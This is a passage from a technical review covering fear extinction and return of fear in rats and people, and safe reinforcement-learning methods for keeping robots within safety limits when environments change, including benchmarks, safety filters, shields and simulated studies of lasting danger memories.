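The second and third groups got the same number of shocks, so the order must have made the difference. In the latent-cause model, a rat shocked on the third tone infers that the old situation continues, and it uses the safe tones to update the old value. The third group heard four safe tones in a row after its first shock, which is more like an abrupt stop.

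Gradually phasing out the shocks was less effective at first, and its benefit appeared only later. In a test the day after extinction, the rats that had received no further shocks froze significantly less than both other groups.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks instead of making them rarer. They first trained rats with a tone and shocks of 0.8 milliamps. Over the next three days, one group heard the tone with shocks of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamps, while another heard the tone alone. Both groups then heard the tone without shocks for one to six days, and the researchers tested them two or three weeks later.

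Each experiment had only about eight rats per group, and the difference was not significant in some tests. But when Kennedy and colleagues pooled all six experiments, the 46 gradually trained rats froze significantly less after the delay than the 47 others. Weak shocks alone were not enough, since neither of two control groups was protected. One got the same weak shocks in a scrambled order, and the other went straight from the strongest shock to the weakest.

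The advantage reversed if the rats had learned the fear in a different box, or if three weeks passed before extinction began. A change of place or a long gap adds to the surprise, so the rats may have stored the weaker shocks as a second dangerous situation instead of weakening their memory of the first. This fits the general theory, but the specific model Kennedy and colleagues simulated had predicted that neither change would matter.

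Evidence from people is weaker. In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024) used the 2013 schedule with 108 participants. Neither group that got occasional shocks lost its fear response, so the researchers couldn't compare how much of it returned. Participants may have noticed the pattern and kept expecting the next shock. Earlier human studies gave mixed results.

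The question matters for exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear in safety. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* that inferring a new, safe cause can reduce fear quickly, but the fear may return if the patient later infers the old cause. Changing the old value takes longer, but the effect should last. Another school of therapists recommends making the safe outcome as surprising as possible to strengthen the new memory. In the latent-cause model, this would leave the old memory intact.

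### An explanation without hidden situations

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, argue that the older model can explain the return of fear if it includes the box as well as the tone. The animal adds the two values, and the total cannot fall below zero:

expected shock = max(w_tone + w_box, 0)

Suppose extinction begins with the tone's danger value at 1 and the box's at 0. Each trial without a shock lowers both by the same amount. When the tone reaches 0.5 and the box −0.5, the values sum to zero, so the animal expects no shock. It is no longer surprised when none comes, and it stops learning. The tone keeps half of its danger value, but the box is now a safety signal that cancels it out.

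In a different box, the first box's −0.5 is missing, so the expected shock is 0.5, which explains renewal. A shock without the tone raises the box's value, which explains reinstatement. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues assume that negative values fade and positive ones don't, much as safe experience fades in Maass's memory while the peak of danger stays. If the box's −0.5 fades by 0.2% per step, it is about −0.07 after 1,000 steps, and the expected shock rises to 0.43. An older experiment supports this one-sided fading. After 35 days, a safety signal reduced animals' fear less than it had after one day, while their fear of the danger signal had not changed.

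Explaining gradual extinction also requires assuming that animals pay most attention to the cues that predict best. Early shocks keep the tone useful as a predictor, so the rat pays attention to the tone instead of the box, and more of the unlearning applies to the tone. If the shocks come late, the box has already become a safety signal.

Two findings distinguish the accounts, but they support different ones. In some experiments, researchers extinguish an animal's fear of two signals at different times and then present both signals in the same test. The fear extinguished earlier recovers more. A fading safety signal from the box can't explain this, because it would affect both fears equally. The second finding, *blocking*, is hard for latent-cause models to explain. An animal that already expects a shock from one signal learns little about a second signal presented with it. The Rescorla–Wagner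 model explains this easily, because a fully expected shock leaves no error to learn from.

Paskewitz and colleagues also proposed a test. If fear recovers because the box's safety signal fades, waiting should increase fear less in a different box, which has no such signal to lose. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test by 2022.

### Recalling the estimate that fits

A designer can use the idea of hidden situations even if it turns out to be wrong about rats. An agent that stores two values for the same corridor, −10 when the floor is broken and 0 when it is sound, doesn't have to relearn the danger if the floor breaks again. If only a broken floor causes harm, the agent can infer from a single accident that the floor is broken, and its estimate goes straight back to −10.

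*SPIRE* (2026) describes an agent with six memory slots, each for one situation. A mature slot holds protected models of what each action does in that situation and how useful it is. The agent checks how well each slot predicts what is happening and, if that isn't enough, makes test movements. It then compares the effects of its actions with the pattern stored in each slot. Depending on the match, it keeps the current slot, returns to a familiar one or, if nothing matches and there is room, opens a new one. The chosen slot determines how the agent acts and where it stores what it learns next.

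Test movements suit some hazards better than others. A robot can press one foot on a floor to find out whether it is slippery, but it can't safely touch a cable to find out whether it is live.

The agent in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) adds a new entry when its existing ones don't explain its observations well enough. It usually did this at the start of an unfamiliar block of trials and not when an earlier block returned. A danger memory should respond the same way to a hazard that comes and goes.

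An agent like this can retain every estimate and still use the wrong one. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the floor is broken. The corridor then has an expected value of −1, so the agent prefers it to a detour worth −2. If the floor is broken, the agent loses 10 even though the correct warning is still in its memory. The agent can also mistake a sound floor for a broken one and take the detour, and the hot stove effect can preserve that error. A clue from elsewhere could correct it, such as finding that a repair crew has fixed the next corridor. But if one inference selects the map for a whole building, one misleading clue can replace every correct estimate at once.

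Slow change causes a different error. If an oil spill dries up gradually, each visit is only slightly better than the agent expected, so it keeps attributing its experience to the dangerous situation and gradually lowers its estimate of that danger. By the time the floor is dry, the agent has overwritten the warning and will have to learn about the next spill from scratch. Gradual extinction works the same way, which helps a patient with a phobia but would make a robot forget a hazard that can return.

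## Do safe-learning methods keep their limits when the environment changes?

Safe-learning methods can keep harm low in a changing environment, but none tested so far reliably stays within its limit during the change. In benchmarks from 2026, an agent that combined a penalty for harm with protection against forgetting caused little harm but succeeded at the hardest tasks only 14% of the time. Robots that recalculate which states are safe have avoided new obstacles and coped with wind in hardware tests, but they need an accurate model of how they move and sensors that detect the change.

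### Counting cost apart from reward

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent two signals at each step, a reward and a cost. The cost measures harm, and the agent has to keep its expected total within a limit d:

maximise V_reward(π) subject to V_cost(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and the two values are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost when following it. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit.

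A separate limit on danger restrains an agent more reliably than a penalty when rewards change. Suppose a robot can take a short route that has a reward of 100 and a danger score of 30, or a long route that has a reward of 60 and a danger score of 10. A danger limit of 15 rules out the short route. An agent that instead subtracts three times the danger score from the reward also takes the long route, because it values that route at 30 and the short one at 10. If the reward for the short route doubles to 200, the agent with the penalty values it at 110 and switches to it, but the limit of 15 still rules it out.

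The limit applies to an average, so it allows occasional severe harm. Nine trips with no cost and one with a cost of 150 also average 15.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) predicts how each policy change would affect the cost and looks for an update that keeps the cost within the limit. *PPO-Lag* adds a weighted cost penalty to PPO, raising the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. If a new hazard appears, the weight therefore rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

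### Elastic weight consolidation

A cost limit doesn't stop a neural network from forgetting how to stay within it. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) tries to prevent forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The agent minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the current task, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is the value that weight had at the end of an earlier task. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, and λ sets the strength of the protection. To estimate Fᵢ for a policy network, the agent takes N states and actions from the earlier task and measures how sensitive the probability of each action is to the weight:

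Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θᵢ]²

The same penalty can protect a value function. In the earlier corridor example, with starting weights of (0, −10), learning that the dry corridor was worth 12 raised the wet corridor's value from −10 to +2. With the penalty, if L_new is half the squared error and λF is 1 for both weights, the first weight settles at 6, so the dry corridor has a value of 6 and the wet one −4. With λF at 9, the values are 1.2 and −8.8.

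EWC keeps the warning in this example, but the agent underestimates the dry corridor's value. The penalty can't lead the agent to weights that fit both corridors, because it pulls each weight towards its old value and training in the dry corridor doesn't change the second weight.

EWC also protects outdated warnings as strongly as correct ones, because the importance F measures how much a weight affected the agent's earlier behaviour, and removing the hazard doesn't change that effect.

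### Three benchmarks for safety and memory

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents can meet both goals at once. They define the problem as maximising reward on the current task while keeping reward on every earlier task within a small tolerance of the best the agent could earn there, and keeping cost within the limit on every task so far, including the current one.

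They built three simulated benchmarks:

- **Damaged half-cheetah.** A two-legged runner earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg, gets one back or has one leg replaced and the other removed, for eight stages in all.
- **Damaged ant.** A four-legged robot with a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second loses its two front or two back legs on the same schedule.
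- **Safe Continual World.** A robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then goes through the sequence again, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side costs 90 per step.

Coursey and colleagues compared plain PPO with three safe methods: CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lag that also accounts for how long the cost has been too high and how fast it is rising. They also tested PPO with EWC and PPO with a replay buffer, neither of which accounts for cost. The agents were told when each task changed.

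The paper's two methods build on PPO with EWC. *Safe EWC* subtracts five times the cost from the reward. *Cost-Fisher EWC* leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to the importance F by one plus that sample's cost. A sample with a cost of 90 counts for only 1/91 as much as a harmless one, which leaves the agent freer to change the weights that produce harmful actions. Both methods protect only the policy network, so the agent can still forget its value estimates.

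To measure forgetting, the researchers compared the agent's reward when it last left a task with its reward when it started that task again. They divided the drop by the amount the agent had gained while learning. An agent that improved from 0 to 2,000 and restarted at 1,500 would score 0.25.

The table shows averages for the half-cheetah over five random seeds and all tasks, with the standard deviation of the cost.

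| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 ± 452 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

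Safe EWC had the lowest average cost and forgot much less than CPO. Its cost advantage over CPO is uncertain, because the gap of about 100 is much smaller than the variation among Safe EWC's own results. An agent can also have a low cost because it runs poorly. The agent with replay forgot the least and rarely broke the speed limit, but it earned only about a quarter of PPO's reward.

Cost-Fisher EWC caused nearly as much harm as PPO with EWC. Letting an agent change the weights that produce a harmful action doesn't give it an incentive to choose a safer one.

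The results don't show how much EWC contributed to Safe EWC. Adding EWC alone to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242. Adding the cost penalty as well reduced forgetting to 0.180, but the researchers didn't test the penalty without EWC.

One variant added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its reported results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, including the standard deviations. That would happen if the added cost had no effect on training. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change how the agent adjusts its weights.

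On the ant, Safe EWC had a cost of 312, compared with 801 to 1,010 for the three safe methods, and earned about the same reward. This benchmark provides little evidence about forgetting because most agents were still improving near the end of the sequence and often did better when they returned to a task.

### Safety at the expense of the task

The robot arm exposed the weakness of Safe EWC.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
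|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC cut the safety cost by more than three-quarters compared with PPO, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, against 89% for PPO. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to the cost penalty. With a multiplier of five, a mug on its side subtracts 450 points from the reward at every step, and episodes last 500 steps. An arm that stays away from the mug avoids that loss but may never reach its goal. The same multiplier suits the half-cheetah much better. Leaving energy use aside, the half-cheetah would have to run faster than 8.2 metres per second to gain reward by speeding.

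Low forgetting means little if an agent hardly learned the task. PPO-Lag's forgetting score was 0.03, but its success rate was 12%, so it had almost no skill to lose. The ranking by cost is also uncertain because costs varied widely. PPO's standard deviation was 245,724, more than twice its average.

### Why cost can rise when the danger hasn't changed

When the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, CPO's cost jumped, even though the mug was just as easy to knock over and the definition of a spill had not changed. The cost jumped again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

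The first jump could also have happened because reaching for a button took the arm past the mug in a way the agent hadn't practised and so had never learned to do safely. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the agent had spent two million steps on the button task.

Changes in the body can also make an agent's old knowledge of safe actions wrong. If the half-cheetah runs at 3.1 metres per second with a leg missing, the same commands might produce 3.5 after the repair. The agent still knows which speeds are too high, but its knowledge of which actions lead to them is out of date. In the researchers' training plots, every method they compared broke the limit more often at the start of a task, even though the limits stayed the same.

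Coursey and colleagues' forgetting score tracks reward on the half-cheetah and the ant and success with the arm, but not cost. An arm that returned to the button task and pushed the button every time could score zero for forgetting even if it also knocked over the mug every time. A matching measure for safety would compare the cost when the agent last left a task with the cost when it returned. Their plots of cost over time show the jumps, but they don't report this measure. They recommend that future methods preserve safety constraints explicitly.

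Safe EWC avoided the jump at the button task, but its low success rate makes this hard to interpret, because an arm that rarely gets near the button has fewer chances to hit the mug.

### Calculating which states are still safe

A robot with a model of its own motion doesn't have to learn every danger from an accident. It can calculate a *safety value function*, which shows from which states it can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative number for a collision. In its basic form, the safety value is

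V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

The maximum selects the action that leads to the safest next state s′. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Later gains cannot cancel out a collision, as they could in an ordinary value function.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall, the present margin is still positive, but the safety value is negative because the car can no longer avoid a collision.

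If the road freezes and halves the car's braking power, the car needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10. A function calculated for the dry road still classifies every distance between 10 and 20 metres as safe at that speed. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) call such states *false positives* in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* and present a way to remove them while the robot is operating.

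A *safety filter* checks each action that a separate controller proposes for the robot. If the action would lower the safety value too quickly, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets the safety condition. Otherwise, the robot takes the proposed action. On the robots tested, the filter runs 50 times a second, while another process updates the safety value function two to five times a second.

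The basic method, RefineCBF, starts from the old function and repeatedly applies a continuous-time version of the calculation above, allowing for the worst disturbance within set bounds. A local change leaves most of the old values nearly right, so updating them usually takes much less time than recomputing the function from scratch.

A change that makes the environment safer leaves the old function too cautious, and the updates gradually relax it. After a harmful change, the basic method guarantees safety only once its calculation has settled. Before then, it can even classify further unsafe states as safe. A stricter version, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, responds to harmful changes in two phases:

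1. **Retraction.** Safety values can only fall. The set of states the robot treats as safe shrinks until the calculation settles, at which point no false positives remain.
2. **Refinement.** Values can rise again, so safe states that the robot excluded during retraction can return. Tonkens and colleagues prove that this phase doesn't bring back any false positives.

During retraction, estimated danger can only increase, so the function works like a danger map that stores the maximum. Unlike with such a map, the robot lifts this restriction once it has a safe set to start from.

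A third version, HJ-Patch, saves time by updating only states near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Its values can only fall, so if someone removes an obstacle, the robot keeps treating the ground there as unsafe, as it would with a permanent record.

### What the refinement guarantees

Tonkens and colleagues prove that, after a harmful change, the stricter version's set of false positives never grows from one update to the next. If the calculation converges, the resulting function is safe, but they give no limit on how long convergence takes.

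The guarantee applies to the function, but a change in the environment can make the robot's current state unsafe, so the researchers say they can't guarantee the robot's safety. For example, if the road freezes when the car is 15 metres from the wall, the car can't stop in time, and correcting the safety value only reveals that.

The method also needs stable periods between changes. Each harmful change sends the calculation back to the retraction phase, and the proofs assume the environment then stays the same until the calculation settles. If the road gets icier every second, new false positives can appear before the robot has removed the old ones. Tonkens and colleagues therefore intend the method mainly for environments that change in steps rather than continuously.

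Researchers tested a map-updating method on a wheeled robot and a small drone, with more trials on the drone. In one test, they knocked a block into the wheeled robot's path. The robot that updated its map backed up and found another way to its goal, while a robot that kept its original map hit the block.

| Drone test | Safe flights with updates | Safe flights without updates |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle hidden behind another | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
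| Wind from a fan in a narrow passage | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The drone that didn't update had no information about the new obstacle or the wind, so these results show that updating helps, but not that this method is the best way to update. In a more demanding comparison, a simulated wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove. Recalculating the whole function from scratch took so long that the robot crashed. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor, while RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough.

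The hardware tests also did not show whether the robots could detect changes on their own, because the researchers simulated the obstacle and wind sensors, tracked the robots' positions with motion-capture cameras, and measured the range of wind speeds in advance. The method also requires a known model of the robot's motion and a grid covering every possible state. The researchers ran it with up to four variables. At 50 points per variable, a grid for four variables has 6.25 million points, and a grid for six has more than 15 billion.

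### Shields that infer hidden changes

A robot can detect some changes only by moving. For example, a floor may look the same but have half the friction. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a *shield*, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces dangerous ones.

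The agent infers the hidden conditions from its recent movements. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that it learned in advance:

predicted s′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + …

The functions g stay fixed, and the agent keeps fitting the weights b to what it observes. Suppose g₁ predicts that a push moves the robot 1 metre and g₂ predicts 2 metres. If pushes have been moving it 1.3 metres, the agent can fit this with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The policy receives these weights as input, so the agent can change its behaviour without retraining.

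If the agent is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. For a hazard it must keep a certain distance from, it gives each action the score

score = predicted safety margin − 2Γ

The agent picks at random from the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the highest-scoring action.

Γ is an estimate of how large the prediction error could be. The formula subtracts it twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle could be wrong. The shield sets Γ using *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to estimate how large the next one could be. With 100 past errors and a target failure rate of 2%, Γ is the second-largest error. If the predicted margin is 0.3 metres, the shield accepts the action when Γ is 0.1 and rejects it when Γ is 0.2.

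Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the average rate of violations:

violation rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε is the long-run share of steps at which no action has a positive score. If δ is 2% and a safe action always exists, the limit on violations is 2%, or 20 in 1,000 steps. If there is no safe action at one step in ten, the limit rises to 11.8%. The proof also assumes that the agent will find a safe action if one exists, which requires enough samples.

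The researchers tested the method in simulation with two robots and four tasks, using three random seeds. They varied gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping between episodes. The final tests used values outside the training range and more obstacles. The researchers gave the competing methods the true values of the hidden conditions, while their own agent had to infer them. Combining the shield with a training penalty for risky actions gave one of the best balances of reward and safety across the tasks. Episodes took about 5–45% longer to run than with the base method.

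The shield's effect was less consistent when the researchers varied the number of actions it sampled. When a simple robot had to press a button, the base method's violation rate was 1.69%. With the shield and the training penalty, the rate was 2.43% for five samples, 1.98% for ten, 2.19% for twenty and 1.58% for fifty. Kwon and colleagues blame large prediction errors, which can make the shield score actions wrongly. Across all eight combinations of robot and task in these tests, the base method's violation rates ranged from 0.6% to 2.5%, so even the best-case guarantee of 2% wouldn't always be an improvement.

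The hidden conditions also stayed fixed within each episode. For the first 100 steps of an episode, the shield collects prediction errors but doesn't yet apply the margin based on them. The agent therefore has the least protection just after the conditions change. If friction dropped mid-episode, the shield would still have a margin, but it would be based partly on errors recorded before the drop.

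### Correcting safety values when the model errs

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, by contrast, start with the widest margin when data are scarce. Their robot learns its safety value function from the predictions of a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from camera images. Overly optimistic predictions therefore make the value function overestimate safety.

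At each step, the robot compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the latest image. These are *latent states*, lists of numbers that the network uses to summarise what the cameras show. The distance between them is the prediction error. The robot then considers every latent state within a radius q of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds there:

V̄ = min V(z), for all z within q of the predicted state

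If V̄ is at or below a set threshold, a backup policy takes over. When the model predicts well, q shrinks and the robot acts almost as it would without the correction.

The radius, q, depends on past errors. In the simulated arm tests, the robot aimed for a q large enough to cover 80% of them. It raised this share by 4 percentage points each time an error exceeded q and lowered it by 1 point each time an error stayed within q. Three errors in a row above q would therefore raise the share from 80% to 92%. A fixed maximum keeps q from growing so large that the robot considers impossible situations.

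The researchers illustrated the method with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone, which the world model had never encountered. When the car entered the zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the backup policy steered the car away from an obstacle. The car crashed with two other adaptive filters, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe measures disagreement among several predictors, but here their predictions agreed and were all wrong. ACoFi checks whether the safety value is consistent with its training target, but both came from the same faulty model.

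In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the timing of the model, the method had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures in those conditions but often stalled before finishing.

They also ran 480 hardware trials in which an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. The trials replayed recorded movements, so they tested whether a filter would intervene at the right time but not whether the robot could then finish the task by itself.

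Like the bound that Kwon and colleagues prove, the guarantee here depends on how often prediction errors exceed the margin. It doesn't extend to a limit on accidents. With the settings for the dustpan task, the theorem gives at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds q on no more than

0.45 + 17/T

of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that is 56%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the ones the researchers used to set the maximum radius, which may not hold if the backup policy makes movements that those runs didn't include. Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

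The correction also comes only after the model has made an error, so it can't make a car more cautious before the car reaches a slippery zone. The method stores the sizes of the model's errors but not their locations, and it leaves the original safety value function unchanged, so the car doesn't learn where the zone is. After a long drive on normal ground, small errors outnumber the large ones and q shrinks again. When the car returns to the slippery zone, its safety estimate is as overconfident as it was the first time, until new errors increase the margin.

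## When does a permanent record pay for itself?

A lasting record of danger is worth keeping when an agent can't know in advance which activity will harm it, can avoid that activity without giving up much, and would lose a lot by carrying on. Maass found this in the September 2026 preprint on nociceptive memory by comparing simulated agents that differ in what they remember. Memory added years to a floor layer's career and cut the losses in a fleet of machines by more than two-thirds, but it shortened the service life of a care robot and made almost no difference to a rover. None of the hidden dangers ever went away, so the experiments don't measure the harm of remembering a danger that has gone.

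### One body and no second try

In Maass's setting, a designer fixes the weights of the agent's policy before the agent gets its body, and only the contents of the agent's memory change during its life. The agents in *You Only Live Once* (2022) also have a single life, but they keep learning for tens of thousands of steps and have to recover from their own mistakes.

Each body has a hidden wear resistance, κ. In every period, the load d that the agent puts on its body lowers the body's condition M, which starts at 1:

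M ← M − d/κ

If two bodies with different resistances do the same work, their conditions differ by about

(1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁) × total load so far

The difference grows only as the bodies wear. Suppose one body has a resistance of 1 and the other 2, and the agent's damage sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To tell the bodies apart from a single reading, with 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the difference in damage must be about 0.29. This requires a total load of about 0.59. By then the weaker body has lost 59% of its condition, so the agent can learn how fragile its body is only by wearing away much of the condition that this knowledge would have helped protect.

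This depends on the sensor being crude. When the sensor had no noise and was equally sensitive in every body, Maass found that an agent's observations could explain 63–75% of the variation in wear resistance. An agent with such a sensor could estimate its own fragility and adjust its work.

### A danger trace and a safety trace

The memory keeps two numbers for each situation. The danger trace P follows the maximum rule, while the safety trace U grows during harmless exposure and fades at every step. With i as the current signal, between 0 and 1, the updates are:

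P ← max(P, i)

U ← (1 − λ_dec)U + λ_rec(1 − i)

The last term applies only while the agent is exposed to the situation. Avoidance is the weighted difference between the traces, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

avoidance = w_P × P − w_U × U

Suppose both rates are 0.1, both weights are 1, and the agent has just received a signal of 0.8 in a corridor where its safety trace is 0. It visits the corridor ten more times without harm, then stays away.

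| Stage | Danger trace | Safety trace | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the injury | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| After 5 harmless visits | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| After 10 harmless visits | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 5 steps after leaving | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 20 steps after leaving | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Avoidance returns without any new harm, much as a rat's fear can return after extinction.

The rates also determine whether safe experience can cancel a warning. During harmless exposure, the safety trace settles at λ_rec/λ_dec, which is 1 in this example. If λ_rec were 0.05, the trace would settle at 0.5, and avoidance would never fall below 0.3, however many safe visits the agent made.

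An agent that stays away from the corridor completely gains no safe experience of it, but safe experience of similar places can lower its avoidance. The full rule applies both traces to nearby situations, with less weight the further away they are. If a neighbouring corridor has a weight of 0.5 and a safety trace of 0.8, it lowers avoidance of the first corridor from 0.8 to 0.4. This could bring the agent back after a repair, but also while the hazard is still there.

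### Why a limit on harm needs a memory

Maass also proves that an agent may need a memory before a limit on harm has any effect. The proof concerns an agent that divides its time among several kinds of work. It chooses the shares a that maximise expected output, subject to a limit τ on the damage signal it expects:

maximise Σ aⱼŷⱼ subject to Σ aⱼĉⱼ ≤ τ

Here ŷⱼ is the expected output of job j, and ĉⱼ is its *felt cost*, the damage signal the agent remembers from doing it. A job the agent has never done, or has forgotten, has a felt cost of 0.

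Suppose laying floors produces 100 units a year at a true cost of 0.6, carpeting produces 90 at 0.5, and screeding (levelling the base layer) produces 75 at 0.3. The limit is 0.38. The agent starts with no experience and learns a job's cost after doing any amount of that job for a year.

| Year | Work chosen by an agent that remembers | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% laying | 0.60 |
| 2 | 63% laying, 37% carpeting | 0.56 |
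| 3 | 63% laying, 37% screeding | 0.49 |
| 4 | 27% laying, 73% screeding | 0.38 |

In year 2, the agent moves to carpeting because it pays the most of the jobs whose physical strain the agent doesn't yet know, even though screeding is gentler. The agent remembers the strain of each job it tries, but it doesn't meet the limit until year 4.

An agent with no memory lays floors full time every year. It receives the damage signal only after it has chosen the year's work, and it forgets the signal before it chooses again. The felt damage of every plan is then 0, so every plan appears to meet the limit. Maass confirmed this on 1,000 simulated floor layers. Those with no memory gained no working years from the signal.

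### When the signal is worth having

A second model deals with sudden incidents. At each step, the agent chooses between heavy work and light work, which earns c less. The chance of an incident is p per step at first. After one incident, it rises to p⁺ under heavy work but stays at p under light work. If each incident costs L, switching to light work after the first one pays when

c < (p⁺ − p)L

For example, if p is 0.1%, p⁺ is 1.4% and L is 100, the threshold is 1.3. The agent should therefore switch to light work if that earns 1 less per step, but carry on if it earns 2 less.

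From this model Maass derives three conditions, all of which must hold for the signal to improve the agent's choices:

- **The threat is individually unpredictable.** If every body failed after the same known load, the designer could write a schedule in advance, and the signal would add nothing.
- **The threat is cheap to avoid.** Otherwise the lost output outweighs the incidents prevented.
- **The threat is expensive to ignore.** A machine that can collect all its rewards early loses little if it breaks afterwards.

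The conditions are necessary, but they don't guarantee a benefit.

An agent can protect itself only while it remembers the incident. If R steps remain and it forgets after one, it gets at most 1/R of the possible gain. With the numbers above and c = 1, light work saves 0.3 per step, so over 100 steps an agent that remembers saves 30 and one that forgets after one step saves 0.3.

### Four simulated worlds

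Maass tested fixed rules in four simulated worlds. Within each world, the rules differed only in what the agent used to choose its work. The cautious rule avoided heavy work from the start without using the signal. The table shows how long each body stayed in service. The months for the rover and the fleet are calculated from the reported percentage gains.

| Rule | Floor layer stops work at age | Fleet machine (months) | Care robot (months) | Rover (months) |
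|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores damage | 55.2 | 75 | 52 | 120 |
| Cautious from the start | 61.5 | 86 | 168 | 301 |
| Uses only the present signal | 56.2 | 76 | 323 | 316 |
| Uses the signal and remembers it | 59.6 | 100 or more | 289 | 318 |

**The floor layer gains because memory helps it find gentler work.** The simulation follows 2,000 knees from age 16 to at most 65. Each year, the worker divides its time among eight kinds of work, and it must leave the trade if its output falls below half that of a healthy worker. Compared with ignoring damage, memory extends its career by 4.4 years, while the present signal alone extends it by 0.5 to 1.0 years, depending on how the program breaks ties between equally good plans. In its last five working years, the worker with memory spends 36% of its time on the gentlest jobs, compared with 1% for the worker without memory.

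About 69% of the workers gained years from the signal and memory together, and those workers gained 6.3 years on average. No worker lost years, but 23% produced less over their careers.

However, the worker that was cautious from the start lasted longer still, and the best fixed plan reached age 61.6. Maass considers that comparison unfair to a newcomer, since both plans rely on knowing which jobs are gentlest. That's reasonable for a single worker, but a robot's designer could often supply this knowledge. When the simulated workers started out knowing how much harm each job typically does, memory's share of the total benefit fell from 76% to 60%. When their starting estimates were 1.5 times too high, memory added nothing.

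The result also depends on whether work rules limit kneeling. In a variant that capped everyone's kneeling, the signal and memory shortened careers by about a year on average. Maass reports this result but doesn't adopt the cap, because the 41% of the day that real floor layers spend kneeling may already reflect their efforts to protect their knees.

**The fleet benefits from a permanent record because each machine has its own hidden weakness.** A machine chooses among eight kinds of work with almost equal rewards. One kind is harmful to that particular machine, but which one is unknown until the first incident. After that, further incidents are 14 times as likely, a figure based on failures in large populations of computer drives. The machine is written off at the third incident. The fleet is the only world in which Maass verified that all three conditions hold.

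Maass also trained policies for the fleet with PPO, using 18 random seeds for each version. The median share of machines lost was 0.15 with both signal and memory, 0.53 without memory and 0.55 without the signal. The signal therefore helped very little when the agent couldn't remember it. Memory also mattered under the fixed rules, where using only the present signal lengthened service by 1%, while remembering it lengthened service by at least 34%. The second figure is a minimum because every machine with memory was still working when the simulation stopped at 100 months.

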